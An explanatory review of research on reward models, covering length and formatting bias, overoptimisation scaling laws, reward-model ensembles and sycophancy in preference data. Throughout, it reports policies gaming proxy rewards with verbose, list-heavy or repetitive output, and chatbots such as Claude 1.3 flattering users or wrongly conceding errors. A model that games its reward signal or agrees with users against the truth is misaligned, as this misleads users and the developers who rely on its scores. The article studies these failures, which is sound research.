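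The improvement from the regression indicates how far a reward model's weighting of style differs from the raters'. In the earlier example, raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A reward model that ignores length gives each answer a 50% chance, for an average loss of 0.693. The regression can add 0.41 in favour of the longer answer, which reduces the loss to 0.673. A model that already favours the longer answer by 0.41 gains nothing from the adjustment. A model that favours the shorter answer by 0.41 starts with a loss of 0.754 and gains the most of the three.

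On the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 labels, the improvement from adjusting for style grew with both parameters and training pairs. The larger models had stopped rewarding style that these raters still favored, which raised their loss. Adjusting for style made little difference on HelpSteer2, whose annotators followed written guidelines under quality control. Those annotators also rated verbosity separately, and the models got worse at predicting that rating as they scaled, which is consistent with their giving less weight to length.

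With the adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter model on the human labels but remained slightly behind on GPT-4's labels. The subjective loss still did not improve with more training pairs, and Wang and colleagues do not settle on a reason. Li and colleagues warn that the regression is observational. For example, explaining the reasoning behind an answer makes it both longer and better, so some of the effect that the regression attributes to style may come from quality.

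Poor labels probably contribute too. In one Arena question, the task is to prove or disprove that if $a$ divides $b$ and $c$ divides $d$, then $a + c$ divides $b + d$. The claim is false, but the voter chose an answer that purported to prove it. WorldPM scored that answer −1.84 and gave 0.76 to the rejected one, which contained a valid counterexample (2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13). Although WorldPM ranked the answers correctly, its loss on this pair is 2.67, nearly four times what it would be if both answers had the same score. Style can't explain the high loss here, because the rejected answer was also longer.

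### Picking one answer out of 256

Wang and colleagues used best-of-N sampling as a more practical check. A 7-billion-parameter chatbot wrote 256 answers to each prompt in two benchmarks, Arena Hard and Alpaca Eval, and WorldPM models chose among them. The chosen answers got shorter on average as the reward model saw more training pairs, and the 72-billion model chose shorter answers than the 7-billion one.

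Whether the shorter answers were rated better depended on the judge. Both benchmarks use a language model as judge, but Arena Hard's instructions are to consider whether answers are helpful, relevant and concise, while Alpaca Eval's are only to choose the best output "from a human perspective". On Arena Hard, the 72-billion reward model was clearly better than the 7-billion one, and results kept improving until about 10 million pairs. Alpaca Eval's uncorrected scores followed length closely and differed little between the two reward models. The 72-billion model reached its best Alpaca Eval result after 0.6 million pairs, so a developer relying on that benchmark would have stopped after 4% of the data.

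### Bias as a symptom of too little training

Wang and colleagues suggest more generally that the weaknesses policies exploit in reward models, such as high scores for polished but unfaithful answers, may come from insufficient training data. On this view, a reward model relies on length because that is the best cue it has learned so far. More training pairs provide more exceptions to that cue, and more parameters let the model learn what the exceptions have in common, so no separate correction for length is needed.

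The steady 82% is strong evidence for this view. A crude penalty on length would also have raised accuracy on the shorter winners, but it would have lowered accuracy on the longer ones. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which two methods of suppressing length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. WorldPM came to rely less on length without losing accuracy on the longer winners.

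The fine-tuning results add support that Wang and colleagues don't mention explicitly. They fine-tuned models on three ordinary preference datasets, some starting from the base model and some from WorldPM, and reported accuracy with and without the style adjustment. The difference between the two is the accuracy a model loses by weighting style badly. The table gives this difference in percentage points for RM-Bench's chat questions, where the task is to spot a planted factual error.

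| Fine-tuning data | 7B | 7B from WorldPM | 72B | 72B from WorldPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | 26 | 17 | 3 | 6 |
| UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs) | 23 | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) | 25 | 16 | 9 | 9 |

The number of parameters made the largest difference. Starting from WorldPM recovered about nine points for the 7-billion model and none for the 72-billion one, so the forum pairs seem to make up for some of what a small model lacks. The size of the ordinary dataset made little difference for the 7-billion model, even though the largest had over a hundred times as many pairs as the smallest. This comparison is rough because the datasets also differ in quality.

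Each figure may also partly reflect quirks of the test set, because the regression can pick up any accidental link between length and correctness. Wang and colleagues found such a link in one coding test and removed the answers written by Claude 3 Haiku, for which phi between length and correctness was −0.62. But a quirk in the RM-Bench questions would affect all twelve figures, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between the two model sizes.

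### How far the result extends

StackExchange is an unusual source of preference data because its users vote on technical answers that they can often test. Its moderators also remove replies with little substance, so the data contain few very short ones. Many of the short answers that remain deserve to win, and few are low-effort. The topic seems to matter little, since a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on the mathematics board did about as well on general benchmarks as one trained on the whole site. But the Reddit and Quora trials stopped at 800,000 pairs, and nobody knows whether 15 million votes from a less strictly moderated forum would have the same effect on length.

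Length and markdown are also the easiest stylistic features to count. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the Chatbot Arena regression to emoji and emotional tone, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that emotional and cultural preferences are hard to capture. In their safety tests, the models got better at handling harmful requests and then levelled off, but late in training their loss rose on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models may be guarding against real misuse, since a question about weapons in a game could yield knowledge that transfers to real ones. The models could equally have learned a new shortcut, relying on alarming words instead of length.

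The human labels used as the reference level throughout also correlate with length. Scale might bring a model's correlation down to that level, but a model that fit the labels perfectly would keep any undue preference for length the voters had. Zero correlation may not be the right target either. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preference is ever independent of length, since people often want detail.

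Better reward models might not stop policies from becoming verbose. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that exploiting length is "not just a bug in the reward model", since it persists across training methods. Lamparth and colleagues point to policies whose answers grew longer when the reward came from a checklist. Criteria that required an answer to include something carried 90.2% of the checklist's weight, and longer answers met more of them, which more preference pairs would not change.

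### Skywork's models and other base families

All the WorldPM models were built on Qwen2.5. The closest thing to a replication in other families is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a series of reward models built on Qwen3 and Llama and trained on 26 million pairs curated by people and language models. These models were tested on RM-Bench. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), each RM-Bench question has correct and incorrect answers in three styles (concise, detailed plain text and detailed markdown). In the "easy" comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in the "hard" ones the incorrect answer does. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on both.

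| Base model | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 90.3 | 54.8 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 93.0 | 59.7 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 92.1 | 67.9 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 91.9 | 70.1 | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 91.3 | 57.8 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 91.5 | 67.8 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 97.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |

The Qwen3 models show a pattern that closely resembles WorldPM's. When style favors the correct response, accuracy is high even at the smallest size, so nearly all the improvement with scale comes when style favors the incorrect one. This is also better evidence than a correlation, because RM-Bench varies style deliberately. The base model matters too. At 8 billion parameters and with the same pairs, the gap for Qwen3 is twice the gap for Llama.

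Size is a poor guide to the gap when training recipes differ. Two 70-billion-parameter reward models from other developers had gaps of 38 and 44 points, both wider than the gap for Skywork's 0.6-billion model. Using more training pairs doesn't help by itself either. In a test with an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the small starting set did not improve the model, while adding curated pairs did. Wang and colleagues had found little benefit from filtering StackExchange, but filtering Quora raised RM-Bench accuracy from 60.9% to 74.4%. The two findings are compatible if StackExchange's voters and moderators had already done most of the curating.

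Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, independently tested two of the Skywork V2 models and five other reward models of about the same size. They had a language model rewrite pairs of answers labelled by people, adding a feature to the worse answer and removing it from the better one. Rewriting for length reversed 12.5% and 15.5% of the V2 models' initially correct choices, and between 21.4% and 38.2% of the other models'. Rewriting for attractive formatting reversed just over 20% for the V2 models and between 35.2% and 50.2% for the others.

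The older Skywork model in that comparison, also built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, had reversal rates of 22.2% for length and 46.8% for formatting. These fell to 15.5% and 20.4% in its successor, V2. Training on more and better preference pairs reduced both biases without a change in model size. But after training on 26 million pairs, V2 still chose the worse answer in about a fifth of the formatting tests it had originally got right.

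Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, judged the same series much less favourably. They compared ten reward models two at a time, using the ten pairs of answers on which the two models disagreed most, and had Claude Sonnet 4 decide which model was right. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the V2 series came last, matching Claude's choice in 24.9% of its disagreements with other models. An older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Gemma came first, with 91.6%. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that fixed benchmarks overstate the V2 models' robustness.

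The subjective-rater problem might also explain this. A version of that Gemma model had a gap of 47 points on RM-Bench, one of the two widest that *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists, so a judge that favors elaborate answers would tend to agree with it. Length alone is unlikely to be the cause, because *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured almost no length bias in 21 language-model judges, though with a single set of instructions. Formatting is a more likely cause, since Zhou and colleagues reversed 22.1% of the correct choices of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model from the judge's developer, by changing the formatting. Having people judge the disputed answers with the markdown removed would help separate the two explanations.

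## What happens when a larger reward model is optimised against

The tests so far mostly scored existing answers. A policy in training keeps writing new ones, and these drift away from the kind labellers compared. Quality usually rises with the score at first, but later the score can keep rising while quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found this pattern using human judges. A policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning had improved by step 79 but was much worse by step 158, although its learned reward had gone up.

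Measuring the whole curve for many reward models would take far more human judgements than most teams can pay for, so researchers use a large reward model in place of human judges.

### A gold model and its proxies

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. OpenAI had built this model, called the gold model, for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its score is the gold reward. A policy wrote pairs of answers, the gold model scored them, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair counted as preferred. Smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then trained on 90,000 of these pairs.

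Gao and colleagues optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, once by best-of-N sampling and once by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and recorded the gold reward throughout. The models are from the GPT-3 generation, but later experiments follow this design.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 sampling selected "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored far higher than the sponge even though its gold reward was −0.34.

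Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward followed two simple curves. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, whose gold reward is set to zero. Then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

with separately fitted $a$ and $b$ for each method. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error. The best-of-N formula then passed a real test: they settled on it using data up to N = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to N = 60,000.

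### Where the peak lies

The best-of-N curve is a parabola. Its slope, $a - 2bd$, is zero at $d = a/2b$, where the gold reward is $a^2/4b$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak is 1.25 at $d = 2.5$, and by $d = 5$ the whole gain has gone. Halving $b$ to 0.1 doubles both numbers, for a peak of 2.5 at $d = 5$. (The caption to the paper's chart of predicted peaks prints $a/2b$ for the height, which is actually the position.)

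The KL divergence of best-of-N is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so the first peak comes at about N = 1,400 and the second at about N = 200 billion. No one draws 200 billion samples for one prompt, so halving $b$ would in practice end overoptimisation under best-of-N.

For reinforcement learning, the peak lies at $\log d = a/b - 1$ and has height $b\,e^{a/b - 1}$. With $a = 1$, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from $d = 2.7$ to $d = 4.5$ and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79.

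Larger proxies had a smaller $b$ under both methods. For best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fitted every proxy size and only $b$ fell. A larger reward model therefore gave about the same early improvement for a given $d$, but the policy could reach a larger $d$ before the gold reward began to fall.

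### Noise, shortcuts and the falling coefficient

Random error in the proxy can't explain a downturn. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Picking an answer that scores $s$ points above average then yields an expected gold gain of

$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If true quality and noise have equal variance, then on average half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. Noise makes optimisation less efficient, but a higher score still means a better answer on average.

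Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to answers unlike those in the training pairs, and give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may learn that longer is better without limit, and optimisation then pushes length past the point where that is true. They interpret the fall in $b$ as larger proxies becoming more robust to this kind of failure. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that larger WorldPM models relied less on length. But $b$ combines every way a proxy can mislead a policy, and Gao and colleagues didn't measure how much of it came from length.

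More preference pairs also helped, though less predictably. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, they gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation, but the coefficients followed no clean trend. Below about 2,000 pairs, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Making four passes through 2,000 pairs instead of one lowered the validation loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different pairs gave 0.655. Random guessing would give 0.693.

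Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at nearly the same KL divergence, so the larger one did not exploit the proxy sooner. Adding a KL penalty acted like stopping training early and did not improve the gold reward at any given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that other training settings might change this result.

### Biases in the gold model itself

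All of these curves treat the gold model's scores as correct. If the gold model learned to overvalue length from its own labellers, a proxy that overvalues length to the same degree shows no error, while a proxy that ignores length appears flawed. The experiment can therefore detect excess bias but not label bias, however large the proxy. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

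In the riddle about the holes, for example, the answer the proxy scored highest at N = 30,000 was that a pothole is "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity". Its gold reward was 0.55, slightly higher than the sponge answer's, so by the rules of the experiment the policy had improved.

Inherited bias can go undetected in the same way. The gold model and the proxies were all GPT-3 models, so any preference they shared from pretraining would count as correct.

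### Five hundred times as many comparisons

Gao and colleagues left open how the peak depends on the number of preference pairs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a formula for this relationship in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold model is a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Using different model families makes it less likely that the proxies and the gold model inherited the same biases, but the gold model's own biases are still treated as correct.

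They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, a Qwen3 policy wrote 8,192 answers, and they looked for the N at which best-of-N gave the highest average gold reward. With $M$ comparisons, the peak gain was close to

$$a + b\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are new constants. For the smallest proxy this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks. A straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%.

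The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. It is 2.53 at 600 comparisons and 3.55 at 300,000, so 500 times the data raises that term by about 40%. The gain can change by a different percentage because of the constant $a$. If the law held up to WorldPM's 15 million pairs, the term would rise by only another 14%.

A formula in plain $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, at 99.0%, and was slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies, the data favoured the square root when the labels were free of noise. The two formulas extrapolate differently: each further 500-fold increase in $M$ adds as much as the one before under $\log M$, but the next one would add only about three quarters as much under the square root.

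Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The law may therefore describe the value of new prompts more than the value of new comparisons. Finding the peak also requires the gold reward. A developer who doesn't have it must guess when to stop optimising, and will usually end up with a lower gold reward than the peak.

The law also held in two other conditions. Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-N with the ideal KL-penalised policy, which they approximated by reweighting the 8,192 answers, and the fit barely changed. They also drew labels at random according to the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed about a third of them, and the formula still explained at least roughly 95% of the variation.

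### Why the ceiling rises so slowly

Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit for a simplified world. Every possible answer has its own independent gold reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the answers relevant. A policy that uses $M$ comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of $K$ can then gain at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

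The proof rests on how slowly the best of many random draws improves. Let $X$ be the largest of $m$ rewards, measured from their mean. For any positive $t$,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[X]} \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{tX}\bigr] \le m\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality. The second replaces the largest of the $m$ exponentials with their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $\mathbb{E}[X] \le (\log m)/t + t\sigma^2/2$, and minimising the right-hand side over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. This bound is about 3.0 standard deviations for 100 draws and 4.3 for 10,000.

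$M$ comparisons include at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of about $2pM$ draws. This gives the second term in the bound. The first term comes from the KL budget, $K$. Best-of-N returns the best of $N$ draws, a gain of about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$, and uses a divergence of roughly $\log N$. Setting that divergence equal to $K$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

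When the budgets are large, one way to come within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the bound is to compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and choose the top relevant one. These comparisons use up the budget of $M$ and rank the answers completely. In practice, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The theorem explains the ceiling better than the downturn. In the construction that nearly attains the limit, the proxy gives each answer its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Optimising harder against such a proxy never lowers the gold reward on average, so the curve levels off instead of falling. The assumption that answers are independent is also strong, because what a real reward model learns about one answer affects how it scores similar ones. Real gold rewards weren't normally distributed either. On all four prompts that Aouad and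 colleagues examined, they had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. The close fit to the data is encouraging, but given these limitations it doesn't confirm the mechanism.

The theorem does not include the proxy's size. In the experiments, the same formula fitted all three sizes, but it could fit well whatever the height of the peak, so the fit does not show whether larger proxies reach higher peaks. An appendix plots the peaks for each size, but neither the text nor the tables give their heights or the fitted constants. Aouad and colleagues' contribution concerns the number of pairs, so the effect of parameter count needs other evidence.

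### Judges larger than the policy

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested the effect of reward model size directly, using short stories. The reward models are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that read two stories and write which is better, rather than scoring each one. The gold model is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on votes for stories on Reddit. The policy learned through a version of DPO in which it kept writing new pairs of stories for the reward model to compare.

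When a policy with 4 billion parameters was trained against judges with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, it reached gold Elo ratings of 1467, 1513 and 1630, averaged over each run's five best checkpoints. Based on a line fitted to all the runs with this type of judge, doubling the judge's size adds about 136 points, enough to win 69% of comparisons. Ratings continued to improve when the judge was larger than the policy.

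The trend was less regular for judges that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, with the 8-billion-parameter judge doing slightly better than the 14-billion one. At every size, these reasoning judges agreed with the gold model on a fixed test set more often than judges that answered directly. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained by the direct judge reached the higher peak. A reasoning judge at an intermediate checkpoint, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better policy than its later version with 82.3%. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers, which is what most benchmarks report for larger models, is therefore an unreliable guide to what happens under optimisation.

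Overoptimisation persisted. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1972 while the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

There is some reason to doubt the gold ratings. In one of the runs with a direct judge, 94% of the stories at the peak opened with the same line. Few readers would call that good creative writing, but the gold model does not compare stories across prompts, so it cannot penalise the repetition. Raychev and colleagues also point out that the gold model and the judges come from one family, so larger judges might do well partly because they share its preferences. When they used a different, much larger Qwen3 model to compare the policies trained with the two types of judge, the direct judges' policies won only 42 of 80 comparisons.

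### Averaging several reward models

Averaging the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble, should cancel some of their mistakes if each model makes different ones. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) reported encouraging results in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using labels from a gold model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human labels and were less optimistic.

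Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five differed only in their random seed, which determined their initial weights and which sample of web text they read. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preference pairs, giving 25 reward models per task and size. Within each group of 25, the models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. For summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

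The reward models disagreed once one of them was optimised against. When one of the largest picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 higher than a random summary. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model scored the pick 1.96 higher, and those with a different pretraining seed scored it 1.68 higher, or 76% of the original gain. That share was 80% for the smallest models and 74% for the mid-sized ones, so more parameters did not close the gap. Much of what a reward model overrates evidently comes from its base model, even when the base models differ only in their random seed.

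Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds worked best, as judged by a larger T5 model trained on the same human labels. At the largest size, summaries chosen from 64 candidates by a single reward model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five reward models that had different fine-tuning seeds, and to 90.0% with an ensemble that had different pretraining seeds.

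Reinforcement learning optimises harder against the reward model. The table gives the evaluator's average score for summaries from policies trained with progressively weaker KL penalties. Each ensemble averages five models with different pretraining seeds.

| Reward model | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.03 | Penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, 220M | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Single, 770M | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
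| Single, 3B | 0.79 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| Ensemble, 220M | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| Ensemble, 770M | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| Ensemble, 3B | 0.96 | 2.00 | 2.37 |

With the weakest penalty, the policy trained on the smallest reward model collapsed, the one trained on the middle-sized model got slightly worse, and the one trained on the largest was still improving. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding about size, here with human labels. At the same penalty, an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models also did better than a single 3-billion-parameter model, though the ensemble had somewhat more parameters in total. An ensemble of the smallest models did not prevent the decline.

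These scores may be too high. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimisation when they instead used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference pairs, to judge the policies. An evaluator trained on the same labels as the reward models can share their errors, though this weakness is milder than it is in a gold model.

### Errors that all members share

A little arithmetic shows how much averaging can do. If each of $n$ reward models has an error with variance $s^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

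$$\rho s^2 + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\,s^2$$

If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five members reduces the variance to 60% of its original value, and no number of members can bring it below 50%. A bias that all members share does not shrink. If every member adds one point for a bulleted list, so do the average, the median and the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty for disagreement, but this doesn't help when the members agree. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that, for KL-penalised policies, a growing ensemble approaches the results of the gold reward if its members' errors are unbiased, but exploitation persists if they share errors.

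Eisenstein and colleagues found several such shared errors. After training for summary quality against an ensemble, the policy wrote summaries about twice as long, and the passages it copied from the original post also doubled in length, approximately. In the human data, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In a separate task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because making fewer claims reduces the chance of error.

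In the human preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. The labellers had shown no preference for lists, so this looks like excess bias. All the ensemble's members shared it despite their different pretraining seeds, though they also had the same architecture, source of web text and preference pairs. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves far from the training data, to answers on which all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

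Mixing model families may not stop a policy from exploiting the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used the average verdict of four small language models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, as the reward. The reward became smoother during training, but the policy still appeared to find strategies that fooled all four. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes more generally that extra judges add less information when their errors are correlated. Different model families may have learned from much of the same web text, and reward models trained on the same human choices also share the labellers' preferences.

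## Agreement with the user, from human labels to the GPT-4o rollback

Sycophancy is the usual example of a preference that reward models learn from their labellers. There is good evidence that labels favour agreement with the user, but the effect is smaller and less consistent than the common account suggests. On that account, people choose answers that agree with them because they like being agreed with, and the reward model learns to score agreement highly. If this account is right, scale can't remove the bias.

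### Agreement in the labels

Sharma, Tong and colleagues first tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. All five chatbots had learned from human feedback, so the researchers looked for the cause in that feedback.

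They took 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features. These included truthfulness, assertiveness and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to the human choices:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Bigr)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum of features as the score, so each $\alpha_i$ estimates how far the labels lean towards feature $i$ when the other features are equal. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) trained on the same data.

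No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. A six-point effect corresponds to a score difference of $\log(0.56/0.44)$, or 0.24.

Agreeing with the user is often correct, but the regression doesn't separate correct agreement from incorrect agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They applied this to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. The last two columns of the table give the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was the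 more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable (%) | Less agreeable (%) | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 24.9 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 19.8 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 14.3 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the source of Sharma and colleagues' pairs, the preference for agreement is much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues take results like this as evidence against the simple idea that annotators teach models to flatter. They also point out that a dataset full of valid claims can favour agreement for good reasons, and a model trained on it can still learn that agreement is good in general. That would be excess bias, and a larger reward model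 that is better at recognising false claims might avoid it.

Chatbot Arena is more worrying, because its voters favoured agreement most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter.

The difference between the datasets may come from who labelled them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may believe the mistake in it. Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, which fits the conjecture, but the three datasets also differ in their instructions, topics and annotators. Having both the prompt's author and a stranger judge the same pairs of answers would test the conjecture directly.

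### Persuasive errors and plain corrections

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model's choices directly. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave that each was true. For each misconception they prepared a short correction, a longer correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The persuasive answer was the one an earlier preference model scored highest out of 4,096 samples.

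The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive answer above the short correction 95% of the time. But the short correction gave no explanation, so a preference for detail would produce much the same result. The longer correction is a fairer comparison. It usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the persuasive answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

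Crowd workers without internet access compared the persuasive answers with the longer corrections. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the users who held the mistaken belief, so their errors probably came from not knowing which answer was true, rather than from being flattered. Better-informed labellers could reduce such errors, but a larger reward model would still learn them from the labels.

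Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model with a short exchange added before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. With this addition, the same model chose answers that were less sycophantic. This suggests that the model already had information about truthfulness that its ordinary scores underused, and making it larger would not necessarily change how it used that information.

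### Optimising against Claude 2's preference model

Sharma and colleagues next used this preference model for best-of-N sampling, choosing from up to 32 answers by a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. Sycophancy fell on two of their tests, as the policy adopted users' wrong answers less often and repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem less often. It remained more sycophantic than when the preference model's input included the request for truthfulness.

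They also followed Claude 2 through its reinforcement learning. As training went on, the model more often repeated users' mistakes about poems and gave warmer feedback on arguments because users liked them. The policy was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training had contributed. But reinforcement learning didn't remove the sycophancy, as it should have if the preference model had strongly penalised it.

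In a harsher test, they told the policy to be sycophantic and had the preference model choose from 4,096 answers. For the hardest misconceptions, the chosen answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred truthful answers would have reduced this to about 25%, so the preference model often scored a sycophantic answer above an available truthful one.

All these results come from a single preference model. They show that a reward model in commercial use sometimes favoured agreement over truth, but they don't compare reward models of different sizes.

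### The graph that started the argument about size

Much of the belief that sycophancy grows with scale comes from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, by Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). In their test, a user gives a short biography that includes an opinion, then asks a question on which people disagree. For example, Alice, a language researcher who thinks recent work on text generation has gone well, asks whether most of that work is on the wrong track. The score is how often the model picks the answer that matches the user's view, and 50% is neutral.

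Larger language models agreed with the user far more often. The amount of reinforcement learning made little difference, and the pattern appeared even before any reinforcement learning, when models had only learned to predict text. Many readers nevertheless cited the graph as evidence that RLHF causes sycophancy. Critics replied that sycophancy rose with model size regardless of RLHF, and that the 22-billion-parameter models became, if anything, less sycophantic with more RLHF training. In their view, large models have simply learned that text expressing an opinion is often followed by more text expressing the same opinion. Perez and colleagues had suggested something similar about conversations on internet forums.

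The graph also included the preference model. At the largest size, the preference model and the base model were less sycophantic than the policies trained with RLHF. The graph's well-known steep rise in sycophancy with size therefore describes language models writing answers, and does not necessarily apply to reward models scoring them. It may still matter for reward models, since they start from base models and could inherit the association.

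Even the result for language models did not hold for OpenAI's base models. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist tested them on the questions about language research, and reported in *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023) that davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time and the newer davinci-002 53.5%. Leo Gao of OpenAI reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. In an earlier run, two fine-tuned OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, agreed more than 90% of the time.

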